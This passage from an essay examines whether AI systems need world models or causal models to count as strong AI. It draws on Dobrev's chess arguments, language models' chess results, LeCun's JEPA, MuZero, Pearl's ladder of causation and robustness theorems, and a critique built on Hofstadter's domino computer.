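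In the chess example, the program would be a function that takes all the moves so far and returns the next one. Dobrev calls it *f*\* and notes that *f* and the initial memory determine it. This weakens his objection, because for any player with a memory, some function of the moves so far makes the same choices. A function that receives only the red light cannot open the lock reliably, but one that receives the record of every press can compute whether the number of presses is odd. So the lack of a separate memory doesn't limit what the program can do, provided that the record fits into its input. The program only has to recover from the record what a player with a memory would have stored.

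His argument about compression is stronger. He says one could treat the whole game so far as the state of the world, but that would be a huge amount of raw material, and a good description keeps only the essential part. A player can forget the order in which two pawns advanced but not whether the king has moved. The lock's list of ten entries differs from its single digit in the same way. Whether a language model compresses its input like this depends on what happens inside it, so researchers have tried to find out by reading board positions from the internal activity of networks.

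Dobrev also reports that his colleague Anton Zinoviev asked whether the same method could approximate the world instead of the expert. The function would take all the moves so far, including the player's own last move, and return the opponent's reply. Dobrev calls it *g*\* and agrees that a program with this function could look ahead to find good moves for itself. He thinks the expert's games would be poor material because they show only the expert's one choice in each position, and so give little information about what would follow from any other move. The games of a random or untrained player would be better. They would need four extra observations, for a win, a loss, a draw and an illegal move, and the player would have to rate an illegal move below a loss.

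He adds that chess helps because every game starts from the same position, so the record forms a tree with many branches, and a program can compare what followed from different moves. A life that never returns to its starting point gives a single path, and the input to the function would then be everything that had ever happened. This is a difficulty for learning from one continuous life, but less of one for a system that learns from millions of separate documents.

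Zinoviev's question weakens the case against language models more than Dobrev allows. A network that learns to continue complete game records has to predict Black's moves as well as White's. From White's point of view, White's moves are the expert's moves to copy and Black's are the world's responses, so the network approximates *f*\* and *g*\* at the same time. Ordinary text likewise contains both sides of a conversation and describes what happened after people acted. Developers now also reward language models for solving mathematical and programming problems through their own attempts. This is learning from experience in a straightforward sense, though it normally ends before the public uses the model.

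What remains of Dobrev's criterion depends on what "try" means. If a program tries to understand the world only when its designers set out to find *g*, then a network trained to predict text is weak however well it understands the world, and the criterion would classify machines by their designers' intentions. If any process that improves a description of the world counts as trying, training a language model may qualify.

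### Language models at the chessboard

Dobrev's test of how much such a network understands is whether it makes only legal moves. To do this, a program that receives nothing but moves must understand the position, which is the state of its world, and he writes that this will be very hard to achieve. If it succeeds, it will probably also play rather well, because it is copying a strong player.

Memorising move sequences is not enough to play chess without seeing the board. After three moves by each side there are already about 119 million possible sequences, so almost every real game soon leaves the ones a program has seen. Whether a move is legal can also depend on small details. A rook can go from one end of a file to the other only if all the squares between are empty, and that may depend on a capture twenty moves earlier. An occasional legal move is weak evidence that a program has an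 internal model of the board, since it could move a knight back and forth for a long time with little information about where the other pieces stood. It is better evidence if the program makes varied and purposeful moves through whole games and rarely breaks a rule.

Language models were already playing chess by September 2023, more than two years before *AI That Thinks in Its Mind* stated that they "cannot play chess because they cannot understand the position on the chessboard". That month, several people tested GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a text, by giving it game records to complete. They put its strength at roughly 1,750 on the Elo scale, on which a beginner may score below 1,000, a decent club player about 1,500 and a grandmaster at least 2,500. It rarely made illegal moves. The researcher Adam Karvonen then trained a much smaller network only on the written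 moves of millions of online games. He reported in 2024 that 99.8 per cent of its moves were legal and that it played at about 1,300 or better.

That rate of legal moves still falls short of Dobrev's standard. If errors occur independently, a player with a 0.2 per cent chance of an illegal move on each turn gets through fifty moves without one in about 90 per cent of games (0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90). A human club player does better when they can see the board, but may not when playing blindfold. We don't conclude from an illegal move in a blindfold game that the player has no idea where the pieces are.

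General-purpose chatbots had more trouble. In August 2025, the data-science platform Kaggle held a knockout tournament for eight of them. They received the position as text along with the moves, so they were not playing blind, and they could retry a few times after an illegal move. OpenAI's o3 won, beating xAI's Grok 4 four games to none in the final. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lost all four of its first-round games to o3 because it kept failing to produce a legal move. Play was modest in quality, and models that could explain the rules of chess sometimes broke them.

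These results date from 2023 to 2025, and newer language models may well do better. They refute the claim that language models cannot play chess. They also contradict a remark in Dobrev's *True AI should not be a winner, but a loser* (2026) that no program plays chess at a human level because programs are either worse than people or incomparably better. The model that scored 1,750 played at the level of a club member. If Dobrev was right in 2024 that legal play requires a grasp of the position, then some language models have grasped it, at least in part.

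### LeCun's different complaint

Dobrev often cites Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, as an ally. They agree that language models will not lead to human-like intelligence, but for different reasons. According to Dobrev, LeCun argued in a 2024 podcast interview that a language model spends a constant amount of computation on each answer, however hard the question. Dobrev restates this as the claim that every language model computes a finite function. He doesn't object to that, because he wants *g* to be a finite function too, so that his program never gets stuck on a single step. He says that such a program can carry out any computation over many steps if it has an endless tape to read from and write on.

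The reply is sound, but it also helps the case for language models. A model that writes out its working before answering uses its own text as a tape, and it can write more for a harder question. The same point applies to Dobrev's complaint that language models cannot add two arbitrary numbers. Few people can add two forty-digit numbers in their heads, but most can with pencil and paper.

LeCun proposes a machine with six modules, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* described while he was still the company's chief AI scientist. All six are differentiable, which means that a learning procedure can calculate how a small change in any of them would affect the result. According to slides from a talk by LeCun (2022), the perception module estimates the state of the world, the world model predicts future states, a cost module computes "discomfort", and an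 actor looks for the best sequence of actions. A configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand, and the sixth module is a short-term memory.

The world model learns by predicting parts of its input from other parts, such as the next frames of a video. This approach is attractive because, according to LeCun's slides, predicting video gives a learner millions of bits per sample, while a reward gives it a few bits once in a while. Chess shows the same contrast on a small scale, since the result of a game has only three possible values while the opponent's moves provide evidence throughout.

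Nobody could predict everything in a video, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, therefore predicts an abstract representation of what comes next rather than every pixel. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the abstract of a June 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2, a system of this type that combines internet video with a small amount of data from robots in action. JEPA's designers build in the lossy compression that Dobrev asks for, but the network learns its own representation, whereas Dobrev wants descriptions in a language made of separate parts.

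LeCun has since left Meta to pursue the idea. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) says that his new company, AMI, reportedly raised $1 billion, and that he accepts that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well. In September 2026 he said in Paris that they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). In October he explained why in Seoul, saying that a system that acts must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, since otherwise nobody can be sure that it will act safely or accomplish its task (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). His world model takes the state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state, which makes it the same as Dobrev's *g* without the observation.

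But LeCun also said in Seoul that language models excel at predictable sequences, such as those in coding and mathematics. A list of chess moves is surely closer to these than to a kitchen or a busy street. A language model that plays decent chess is therefore a problem for Dobrev's view but hardly for LeCun's, because LeCun thinks understanding language "turns out to be easy" but understanding the real world is not.

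LeCun's evidence is that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. These gaps are real, but they don't show what causes them. Engineers have long built self-driving cars that predict where other vehicles will go, so those cars fall short even with a model of traffic. Perhaps they need a much better model, as LeCun believes, but then the problem is the model's quality rather than its absence. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, because he is building a company on it. In any case, when he says that AI must have a world model, he is making an engineering claim about how to build machines that act reliably in the physical world. That claim doesn't require anything without a world model to be weak by definition.

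### Rules given, rules learned and no search

Chess programs had models long before anyone trained a network on lists of moves. A conventional engine stores the position, follows rules that its programmers wrote and searches possible continuations. Its play therefore depends on both a state and a function *g*. But it only plays chess, and List gives chess computers as examples of weak AI. A criterion that requires only that a system have a model, or even that it use one, is therefore too lax. A chess engine is a better counterexample than the Coke machine because it uses its model to plan and beats every human player.

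| Program | What it receives | Where the rules come from | Looks ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| conventional engine | the position | its programmers | yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | the position and recent history | its programmers | yes |
| MuZero (2019) | the position and recent history | mostly its own games | yes |
| DeepMind's network without search (2024) | the position | its programmers list the legal moves | no |
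| language model trained on games | the moves so far | the game records | no |

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games. It played against itself, and a neural network learned from the results which moves looked promising and who was likely to win. During a game, the program used the rules to generate future positions and the network to judge them. Within hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it played better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest engines. It discovered a great deal about good play, but it never had to find *g*, because the programmers had supplied it exactly.

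MuZero had to learn its own model of chess. It learned three functions. The first turned the observed position into an internal state, the second took an internal state and a move and gave the next internal state, and the third estimated from any internal state what to play and who would win. Its search ran entirely on these internal states. The programmers still told it which moves were legal in the actual position, but inside the search it had to rely on what it had learned. It matched AlphaZero at chess, and the same method, trained afresh for each game, also mastered Go, shogi and dozens of Atari video games.

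By almost any reading, MuZero seeks a model, yet it is still a weak system in List's sense because each trained version plays a single game. Strictly, Dobrev's sentence about weak AI gives only a necessary condition for strong AI, which is that the system tries to understand. To tell weak systems from strong ones, a criterion would also need every system that tries to understand to be strong, and MuZero is a counterexample.

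One could object that MuZero doesn't really seek anything. It plays to win, with some randomness to vary its games, and unlike Dobrev's blind player, it never makes a move just to find out how a piece works. Its model is also only as accurate as its play requires. Jinke He, Thomas Moerland and colleagues found in 2023 that the model became unreliable when they used it to evaluate ways of playing unlike those MuZero had practised. If the rules changed after training, the trained network would keep predicting by the old ones, much as the system with the digit did after the lock was repaired.

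Dobrev's thesis distinguishes the program that learns from the trained program that results. MuZero's learning program seeks a model, while the trained program only has and uses it. The same is true of language models if "try" is read generously. A criterion about seeking must specify which program it applies to and what counts as seeking. A stricter criterion that required deliberate experiments in an unfamiliar world might exclude MuZero. Games that come without instructions test for something like that.

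DeepMind's 2024 chess network is a clear case of copying an expert. Anian Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate the possible moves in positions from ten million online games, then trained a network of up to 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. To choose a move, a program lists the legal moves, uses the network to rate each one, and picks the highest-rated move without searching ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 against human players in fast online games. The network corresponds to Dobrev's *f* with the board visible, and its rating supports his prediction that copying a strong player produces strong play once the position is known.

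The network's lack of a plan sometimes showed. When it had several winning moves, it might choose one and then another without making progress, so the team let Stockfish take over once the win was certain. It also couldn't tell when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw, because its input did not include earlier positions. The game's history was a hidden state that mattered here, and a program without memory missed it. But these are small defects in a player of grandmaster strength. How well a system plays chess doesn't show whether it is looking ahead in a model or has absorbed the results of someone else's looking ahead.

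### Understanding everything and playing at random

In the 2024 paper, Dobrev required a generally intelligent program to have a description of the world, reason several steps ahead and choose the best outcome. By 2026 he had dropped the requirement to choose well and was treating strong AI and artificial general intelligence as the same thing.

Dobrev's earlier definitions were about success. In 2000 he proposed that AI is a program that copes no worse than a human in an arbitrary world. He made this precise in *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition* (2022). The ideal policy considers all worlds that a Turing machine, an abstract computer, can describe with *k* internal states. It keeps those that agree with everything the agent has experienced so far and prefers the action with the best average result across them, as *k* grows without limit. No computer can carry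 out this procedure exactly, so AI is any computable policy whose expected results come close enough. Dobrev also described a program that meets the definition by first looking for the simplest worlds that fit its experience and then planning in them, but he admitted that it was far too slow to use.

This definition would exclude MuZero and every chess engine because it requires success in arbitrary worlds, and they do badly in most other worlds. It doesn't specify what must happen inside a program. The need for a model follows only from an argument in Dobrev's 2026 paper. Success in nearly every world cannot be luck, so a successful program must be able to predict what its actions will lead to. It must even predict things that don't matter to it now. If you are choosing between two equally good restaurants and don't care whether you meet an acquaintance who is in one of them, you don't need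 to know where he is. But a program that has to cope with any world cannot tell in advance which facts will affect its rewards.

In 2026 Dobrev concluded that requiring an AI to succeed is too strict. The slides for his talk *True AI Should Be a Loser, Not a Winner* compare the standard definition to a university examination, which a clever student may choose to fail. His extended definition requires only that a program knows what is happening, which he equates with having a world model, and that it can predict future developments well enough. One program that meets this definition would have the motto "I understand everything, but I do not care and play randomly". An outside observer could not distinguish it from a generator of random actions. In the English abstract of his paper of the same title, Dobrev accepts that a program may be intelligent even if it never uses its knowledge or shows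 it in any way.

The random player is more like a patient who is awake but completely paralysed than a student who fails on purpose. The student has to avoid the right answers, so a suspiciously low mark would show that she knew them, just as reliably finding the worst move would show that a chess program could recognise good ones. Random moves don't show what the player knows. Nobody would call the paralysed patient unintelligent because she can't press a button, so a purely behavioural criterion is too demanding. Dobrev's new definition rightly avoids that mistake.

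Dobrev's newer definition is also too lax, because as worded it doesn't require that the program can understand more than one world. A chess engine qualifies, since it knows the position and can predict the consequences of any move, and it could still do so if dice chose its moves. If Dobrev means that the program must be able to understand nearly any world, as his older definition demanded, the engine no longer qualifies. Breadth would then separate strong from weak again, but it would be a breadth of understanding that the program need never display.

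The random player also makes the evidence much harder to obtain. An engineer who altered the model and watched the program play would learn nothing, because no change to the model affects the moves. Nor can a defender of the program answer Searle's claim that models exist only for observers by pointing to the model's effects, as one could with the harbour ledger and its cranes. The engineer can still compare the program's internal state with the game as it goes on. If the program has a model of the board, which a mere generator of random moves would lack, its internal record of a square should change when a piece arrives there, and its predictions of legal replies should be correct even for positions she has never shown it.

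## A drug, a recovery and two causal models that fit the same data

A program can learn how a bishop moves by watching games, because a bishop moves the same way whoever is playing. But a program that learns from medical records may predict correctly which patients will recover and still be badly wrong about what would happen if doctors treated them differently. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, saw this kind of limitation as an obstacle to strong AI. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he argued that the learning systems of the time worked almost entirely without a model of reality, so they could not reason about actions or about what might have been, and therefore could not serve as the basis for strong AI.

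Pearl uses "strong AI" to mean human-level AI, so his question differs from Searle's. The man in the Chinese room could follow Pearl's equations without understanding them, just as he follows any other rules. Pearl is interested in what people can do that other animals cannot. Eagles evolved superb eyesight over millions of years, while people built eyeglasses and telescopes in barely a thousand. Pearl credits this to people's mental representation of their surroundings, which they could alter in imagination to ask "What if?"

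### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association are about how seeing one thing should change one's belief about another. For instance, a shop can learn from its sales records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The notation is *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* among cases where *x* holds.

Intervention questions are about what would happen if somebody changed something, such as doubling a price. Past sales may not be enough to predict the result, since earlier prices may have risen for reasons that also affected demand. Pearl writes *P*(*y* | do(*x*)), where "do" means that someone sets *x* instead of merely observing it.

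Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if the past had been different, given what actually happened. For example, what would Joe earn if he had finished college, given his present salary and the two years he completed? A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions, and one that can answer those can also answer questions about associations, but the reverse does not hold.

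Suppose a hospital's records show that half of its patients take a drug. 80 per cent of those who take it recover, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. The hospital wants to know what would happen if it gave everyone the drug.

In model A, the drug raises any patient's chance of recovery from 20 to 80 per cent, and nothing else links taking it with getting better. In model B, the drug does nothing. Half of the patients have a mild form of the disease and always recover, while the other half have a severe form and never do. People with the mild form find it easier to get to the pharmacy, so 80 per cent of them take the drug, compared with 20 per cent of those with the severe form. Out of 100 patients, 50 take the drug, and the 40 mild cases among them recover. Of the 50 who don't take it, only the 10 mild cases recover.

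| | Recovery among takers | Recovery among the others | Recovery if everyone takes it | Recovery if nobody takes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

More records of the same kind would make the first two columns more precise, but they wouldn't help choose between the models, which agree on those columns. The uncertainty is also wider than the table suggests. Out of 100 patients, 40 took the drug and recovered and 10 took it and did not, so a rule that everyone must take it would change nothing for these 50. The records don't show how the other 50 would have responded to the drug. Without further assumptions, the recovery rate if everyone took it could be anything from 40 to 90 per cent.

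An experiment would settle the matter. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, severity no longer affects who takes it, and recovery among takers will be 80 per cent in model A and 50 per cent in model B. The hospital could also record severity, *z*, and use a formula that Pearl gives:

*P*(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ *P*(recovery | drug, *z*) × *P*(*z*), summed over the values of *z*

In model B this gives 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½. But the formula is correct only if nothing besides severity affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Pearl points out that the data can neither confirm nor refute this assumption, so it has to come from outside the data.

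Even a perfect experiment leaves some counterfactual questions open, because nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared untreated. Suppose that a trial confirms model A's figures, and that Maria took the drug and recovered. The trial does not settle whether she would have recovered without it. If the drug never harms anyone, 20 patients in 100 recover either way and 60 recover only with the drug, so the chance that Maria needed the drug to recover is 60 in 80, or 75 per cent. But if the drug prevents recovery in the 20 who would have got better without it and cures the other 80, the trial would give the same figures, and Maria would certainly have needed the drug.

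Pearl has therefore established a mathematical "must" about data. A system of any design or size that has only the hospital's records, and no assumptions about causes, cannot know what the drug does. So learning machines are stuck at the first level only if they never receive anything but records of this kind. A system that chooses when to press the lock's button, for example, is already running experiments.

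### What an agent must know to adapt

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, set out to show that any agent able to cope with enough changes needs a causal model to do so.

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it has to act. Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, consider shifts caused by interventions on the environment, such as fixing a variable's value, adding a constant to it, or swapping the two values of a binary variable. They also include random mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a certain probability. The agent is told which shift has occurred and must choose a policy without retraining. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. They call an agent robust if its regret stays below some small limit δ under every such shift.

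They prove that the choices of a perfectly robust agent, one with no regret, reveal the true causal model of everything that affects its payoff, including the graph of what causes what and the probabilities. If the agent has a little regret, its choices reveal an approximate model, which may miss some weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to δ while δ is small. They also show the converse, that a causal model is enough to work out good policies for all these shifts.

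A bet illustrates the method of proof. An agent may bet that a randomly chosen patient will recover. It wins 3 points if the patient recovers, loses 2 if not, and gets nothing if it declines. The expected score from betting is positive when the chance of recovery, *p*, satisfies 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, which means that *p* is above 40 per cent. A researcher tells the agent that with probability *q* every patient will get the drug, and that otherwise something will prevent anyone from recovering. The chance of recovery is 0.8*q* in model A and 0.5*q* in model B. As the researcher raises *q*, an agent that chooses perfectly starts to bet at *q* = 0.5 if model A is true and at *q* = 0.8 if model B is true. From the switching point, the researcher can calculate what the drug would do if everyone took it, without asking the agent about the drug. Richens and Everitt repeat such steps until they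 have identified every cause of the payoff.

The theorem assumes that the researcher knows the payoffs and which variables to ask about, and that no single choice is best in all circumstances. It does not cover the vanishingly rare environments in which a cause happens to leave the average payoff unchanged. More importantly, it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment on which its payoff depends. Betting on a patient's recovery meets this condition, but prescribing the drug does not. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep sorting patients well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

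*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that handles tools in a factory. This removes the most restrictive assumption about the task. But the agent must still do well after interventions on all the variables in its environment, which no doctor could do. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes still reveal some causal knowledge, though not the whole model.

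### Who tells the agent what has changed?

The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* praises the theorem but objects that real agents must discover changes through their senses, whereas the agent in the proof is told which intervention has taken place. One of the theorem's authors replied that adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that can do the harder task can also do the easier one by ignoring what it is told, so the theorem applies to it too.

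The reply is logically correct, but it makes the theorem apply to fewer agents. If nobody tells the bettor about a change and it can't see the ward, it will make the same bet after every intervention and will often be wrong. It isn't robust, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent with senses avoids this problem only to the extent that its observations show what has changed.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study the case where nobody tells the agent about the change. Suppose a doctor works in two hospitals that look exactly alike, but the drug cures patients in one and harms them in the other. To do well in both, the doctor must remember something from earlier patients that differs between the hospitals. Yamin and colleagues prove more generally that if the same observed situation calls for different actions in two environments, an agent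 that does nearly as well as possible in both must tend to remember different things in each when it reaches that situation.

A single digit meaning "the drug works here" would satisfy this requirement, so meeting it doesn't show that the agent has a full causal model. For that, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the agent's memory is enough to predict the value of each action for a rich set of additional goals. Someone could then decode from the memory approximately how the environment responds to each action. The assumptions in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) allow one to recover the probabilities of the next state after each action but not, in general, how the parts of a state at one moment cause one another. One might then learn from an agent's choices that patients improve after treatment, but not whether the fever causes the headache. *General agents contain world models*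 (2025) proves a related theorem about agents that pursue new goals in an unchanged environment.

The LessWrong post also objects to the term "world model", because the theorem is about behaviour. A researcher can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's answers, but the proof does not show that the agent consults such a model when it chooses. The post compares this with a well-known theorem in decision theory, by which an observer can work out a utility function from a person's consistent bets. That theorem does not show that the person calculates with a utility function.

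This objection seems right. If a program stored a huge list of the best bet for every announcement, up to some fine precision in *q*, its choices would reveal nearly the same causal model as those of a program that calculated the drug's effects. The theorem therefore shows that the function from announcements to policies must contain the information. In the first section's terms, a robust agent contains a causal model in the sense that an outsider can recover one from its behaviour. The theorem doesn't distinguish the lock's single digit from its list of ten entries, or show whether the agent looked for its model or received it from a programmer.

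### Causes in writing

Language models learn from text rather than from the bare columns of a hospital's records, and text contains sentences such as "the doctors tossed a coin to decide who got the drug, and 80 per cent of those who got it recovered". A program that learns from this sentence has information about an intervention even though it has never treated anyone.

Pearl came to accept this point. In an interview with his co-author Dana Mackenzie, he said that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof, because he had not considered that the training text might contain causal information (Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*). He had tested ChatGPT on an example from their book, in which a captain signals to two soldiers, both fire, and a prisoner dies. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. ChatGPT began with remarks about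 the danger of shooting people. After some prompting, it explained that the second soldier's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, and Pearl gave this answer an A+.

This concession does not affect the mathematics of the three levels. Pearl gave up the assumption that a program trained on recorded data receives only associations. A forum post that welcomed the interview, *at 87 pearl is still able to change his mind*, makes much the same argument against his earlier view. It holds that a learner can learn about causes if its data describe them, if the data record what agents knew, did and brought about, or if the learner can act for itself. Pearl changed his mind only in part, as the post notes. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT still had no causal model, because it would need prompting from scratch for a problem about inoculations with the same structure as the firing squad. This claim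 concerns how well the system transfers what it has learned, and tests on later models could refute it.

Pearl was also doubtful about systems that learn by acting, which he placed at "level one and three-fourths". He said that a program that has played many games of chess can learn that one move wins more often than another, but can infer nothing about a third move it has never tried. That is too pessimistic. Nearly every chess game soon reaches a position that MuZero never encountered in training, and it can still evaluate the moves there because its network generalises from similar positions. Pearl's doubt is better justified when the rules change, because the trained network would miss the change.

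Pearl has since offered a different reason for doubt. *scaling wont get you to agi* (2026) quotes a social media post giving his view that no amount of scaling will turn language models into artificial general intelligence. In the post's words, the models learn "from the map, not the territory". When hospitals collect data on treatments, for example, the models receive only doctors' written interpretations, never the raw data.

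In the drug example, the raw records don't show which of the two causal models is right. A competent written report of a trial would be far more useful than a million more rows. Models trained on what doctors write do inherit the doctors' mistakes, as medical students do. Pearl himself told Mackenzie that one can learn a lot of causal information from books.

How well language models use this information is harder to establish. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues described in words which variables were correlated and asked whether a causal claim followed. The seventeen models they tested did little better than chance. Further training helped only when the wording and variable names stayed close to the training examples. Those models are now several generations old, but in *Better Think Thrice* (2026), Lin, Xu and colleagues still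 described language models as brittle on counterfactual questions despite strong scores on reasoning tests. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) also concerns a breakdown in their counterfactual reasoning. Lin and colleagues devised a way to check whether a model carries out interventions and counterfactual predictions consistently. Using it to reject inconsistent answers improved performance on reasoning tasks without any retraining, so at least some of the failures came from models that could produce a better answer but did not do so reliably.

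High scores on such tests also need careful interpretation, because a system can earn them by reasoning from causes it has read about, even if it couldn't find out for itself whether the drug works. *METER* (2026) includes an intervention question about what would follow from a procedure to open a blocked artery. The passage supplies the causal rules, so the model only has to apply them to conclude that the procedure clears the blockage and that blood flow then returns. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explicitly distinguishes "intervention" in this textual sense from manipulating the process that generates the data.

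Wu and Yu conclude in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that models such as GPT-4 have refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that it is still worth equipping agents with an engine for causal inference. That seems fair. Pearl's formulas remain the right way to calculate the drug's effect once somebody has settled the assumptions, whether a person or a language model does the calculation.

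### Doctors who got it wrong

People often confuse the two models of the drug. For years, many doctors believed that hormone therapy after the menopause protected women against heart disease, because women who took it had less heart disease than those who did not. In 2002, a large American trial of one common combination of hormones instead found more heart disease among the women who received it. The women who had chosen the therapy were on average already healthier and better off, which probably explains part of the discrepancy. The doctors made this mistake despite having human-level intelligence. According to the summary *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, Pearl said in a 2024 interview that people take shortcuts because their resources are limited, and that these shortcuts lead to biases and errors.

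A criterion for strong AI that required a correct causal model of everything that matters to a system's goals would be too demanding, because no person would meet it. Pearl doesn't ask for that much. In an interview published by the software company causaLens, he described a causal model as an economical representation that can answer the class of questions one expects to ask. But a small program could meet that description by storing model A and applying the formula. It would correctly report that 80 per cent of patients would recover if everyone took the drug. A criterion that this program passes is too lax, because the program can answer Pearl's "What if?" only about one drug.

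Something in between would fit the human case better. The doctors were wrong about hormones, but medical researchers had the means to discover the mistake and eventually used them. Pearl told Mackenzie that a machine that chooses its next experiment should also be able to revise its theory based on the result, and that no machine could do so as of 2023. *ACED-Bench* (2026) tests how agents built on language models acquire causal evidence and act on it. Such an agent, given the hospital's records, should notice that they fit both models and ask for a coin toss to decide which patients get the drug before it recommends the drug to everyone.

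## A computer made of dominoes and the demand for explanation

*Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) uses the example of a computer made of dominoes to argue that a system could answer every one of Pearl's "What if?" questions about a machine and still not know why the machine behaves as it does. The paper responds to people who treat an internal model as a sign of understanding, such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2023 that language models understand the world to some extent because they build models of it. Gupta and Pruthi argue that having a world model doesn't amount to understanding, though they don't deny that AI can understand things.

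### Why one domino stays up

The example comes from Douglas Hofstadter's book *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007). A spring stands each domino up again shortly after it falls, so signals can run along the same row repeatedly, split, join and loop. With enough dominoes, one can build a network that tests whether a number is prime. To test 641, the user places 641 dominoes in a row at the input and tips the first one. The network then tests whether 2, 3, 5 and other possible factors divide 641. If one does, a signal runs down a row called the divisor stretch, and otherwise a signal runs down the prime stretch.

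When the input is 641, no domino on the divisor stretch ever falls. If someone asks why a particular domino there stayed up, a system that tracks every domino can answer that its neighbours never fell either, and can then trace their neighbours until it has described the entire run. Gupta and Pruthi think this answer, though true, misses the reason, which is that 641 is prime.

The tracker has plenty of causal knowledge. It can work out what would happen if someone removed a domino or added two at the input, but it has to simulate the whole run again each time. Someone who knows that the machine tests for primes can say at once that the domino will also stay up for 643, another prime, and that an electronic prime tester would give the same answer.

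But primality is also only part of the reason. Suppose the builder forgot the test for 23, and the user enters 529, which is 23 × 23. The domino stays up even though 529 is not prime. The tracker predicts this, but someone who knows only the machine's purpose would expect the domino to fall. Even for 641, primality explains the standing domino only because the machine tests for factors correctly. Fully understanding the machine would require knowing both descriptions and how they are related.

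### Checking a proof and picturing an atom

We can also treat a proof as a series of states, in which each line follows from earlier lines by a rule. A system that tracks the states can check every step. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that before most people say they understand a proof, they also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. They are dissatisfied if the steps seem "engendered by caprice".

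Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with a proof that Don Zagier published in 1990, in a single sentence. It shows that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For example, 641 = 25² + 4². The smaller prime 13 shows how the proof works:

1. List the triples of positive whole numbers for which *x*² + 4*yz* = 13. There are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1).
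2. Zagier gives a rule that pairs off such triples and always leaves exactly one over. Here it pairs the second with the third, leaving the first. The number of triples must therefore be odd.
3. Now pair the triples differently, by swapping *y* and *z*. Because their number is odd, at least one must be left over, and a triple is left over only if *y* = *z*.
4. Here that triple is (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 3² + 4 × 1 × 1 = 3² + 2².

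Many mathematicians can check Zagier's proof easily but struggle to understand it. According to the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, someone who understands a proof can pick out the key step, explain why the construction was a natural one to try, and outline the strategy. Gupta and Pruthi argue that merely tracking logical states provides none of these abilities.

However, a model that can predict the effects of changing a proof does provide part of what Poincaré wanted. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, describe the philosopher James Woodward's view that seeing how things are connected means being able to say what would happen if they were different. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes starts from a supposedly complete list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. Every prime on the list would divide the result without the 1, but adding it means that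 each leaves a remainder of 1, so the result must have a prime factor missing from the list. A system that knows what goes wrong without the 1 knows why it is there. It may still not know how anyone thought of Zagier's triples, but a mathematician who has followed every step may not know either.

Gupta and Pruthi's last case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom. In this theory, electrons can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, and when an electron jumps inward, the atom emits light whose frequency depends on the energy lost. Someone can picture this clearly and still wonder why anyone would propose it. Bohr wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. The philosopher Karl Popper held that someone who doesn't know this was Bohr's problem will not understand the theory as a solution to it.

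Popper is surely right about understanding a theory, but that is different from understanding atoms. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying what a system is supposed to understand before asking whether it does. A system could predict very well how atoms behave without any information about Bohr's reasons, and Popper's point gives no grounds for saying it doesn't understand atoms.

### Primality as one more state

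Gupta and Pruthi anticipate the reply that a richer model could include "641 is prime" as a state linked to the positions of the dominoes. They answer that if states can stand for mathematical properties, strategies and historical motives, a defender of world models can explain away any failure by adding another state. The claim that world models capture understanding would then be almost impossible to refute. It would also be circular, because it would mean that a model captures understanding if somebody puts the understanding into its states.

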